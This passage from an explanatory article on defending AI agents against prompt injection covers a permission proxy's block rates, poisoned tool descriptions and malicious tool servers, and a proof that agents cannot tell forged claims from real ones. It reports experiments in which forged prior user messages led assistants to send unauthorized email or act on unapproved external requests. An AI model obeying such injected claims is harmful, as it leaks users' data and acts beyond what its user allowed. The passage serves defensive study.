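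The completion rates come from fairly easy tasks. On a set of harder, harmless tasks, ChainCaps wrongly interfered in 45% of cases, or in 20% when it cleared the accumulated limits between tasks.

The results also depend on the manifests, the files that describe each tool's data sources and effects. In a separate test, ChainCaps blocked every attack and let every harmless task finish when it used manifests written by experts. It blocked 90.9% of the attacks with manifests written using a checklist. With naive manifests, it blocked only 27.3% and also stopped half of the harmless tasks.

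If a tool runs on a remote server, its manifest has to treat that server as a destination for data, because every argument leaves the user's computer. Someone writing a manifest for Invariant's addition tool could make the serious mistake of describing addition as a calculation with no outside effects. A malicious server can also have effects that its manifest doesn't mention, such as the hidden copies that `postmark-mcp` sent.

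### When an attack looks the same as an honest request

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) argue in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* that better training and detection can't entirely eliminate prompt injection. They note that the security organisation OWASP ranks it first among the risks to applications built on language models. Many defences treat prompt injection as a command hidden in data, but whether an agent should act often depends on whether an unverified claim in the text is true.

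Suppose the calendar tool's description includes a claim that Mira's employer requires customer details in every invitation. The employer may really have adopted that rule, or an attacker may have made it up. If the agent sees the same description, history and check results either way, it cannot treat the two cases differently.

Let *p* be the probability that the agent includes the details. It makes a mistake with probability *p* if the rule is false, and with probability 1 − *p* if the rule is true. The two add up to 1:

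*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1

At least one of the two error rates is therefore 50% or higher. An agent that always includes the details falls for every such attack, and one that never includes them breaks the genuine rule every time.

The proof assumes that the two situations look identical to the agent, that the attacker can create the false one, and that there is a settled answer about which action is appropriate in each. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that they haven't proved that such a pair exists in every deployment. If the agent can check the rule with a trusted source, the situations no longer look the same and the theorem doesn't apply. Their broader claim that an attacker can always construct a suitable context goes further than the theorem, because it depends on how many claims agents will remain unable to verify.

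Their experiments show how convincing such claims can be. An attacking model wrote emails to an assistant based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose user hadn't authorized it to send anything. The attacker had three attempts per scenario and could revise its email up to 15 times in each. The assistant sent a message in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, compared with 0.67% for the unrevised emails. The most common trick was to invent an earlier message from the user and quote it in the thread. The best emails also worked on GPT-5.4 in 63.3% of cases, without further changes.

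These attacks came through email, so the success rate doesn't directly apply to tool definitions. The assistant was also instructed to send mail without asking the user whenever it judged that appropriate. Asking the user first would have exposed the invented message.

In another test, an agent received a permitted internal request together with an external one that its user hadn't approved. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely carried out the external request (6% of scenarios), while GPT-5.4 did so about a third of the time (34%) and GPT-5.2 about two thirds (65%). When the user said that external messages needed approval, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two. The models could still fail to follow this rule because it was only a written instruction.

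A permission enforced by ordinary software is stronger because it holds even if the description misleads the model. If customer records may not go into invitations, the software sets *p* to zero for that action. As long as the manifests are correct and there is no hidden route around the proxy, the poisoned description can't get the records into an invitation. As the theorem predicts, the software also blocks the invitation when the employer's rule is genuine.

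Mira or an administrator can then check whether the rule exists, which the agent didn't know, and make an exception by releasing the data for that one call. However, permissions don't prevent misuse of the actions they allow. If the assistant may cancel meetings and a poisoned description leads it to cancel the wrong one, the permissions won't block the call.
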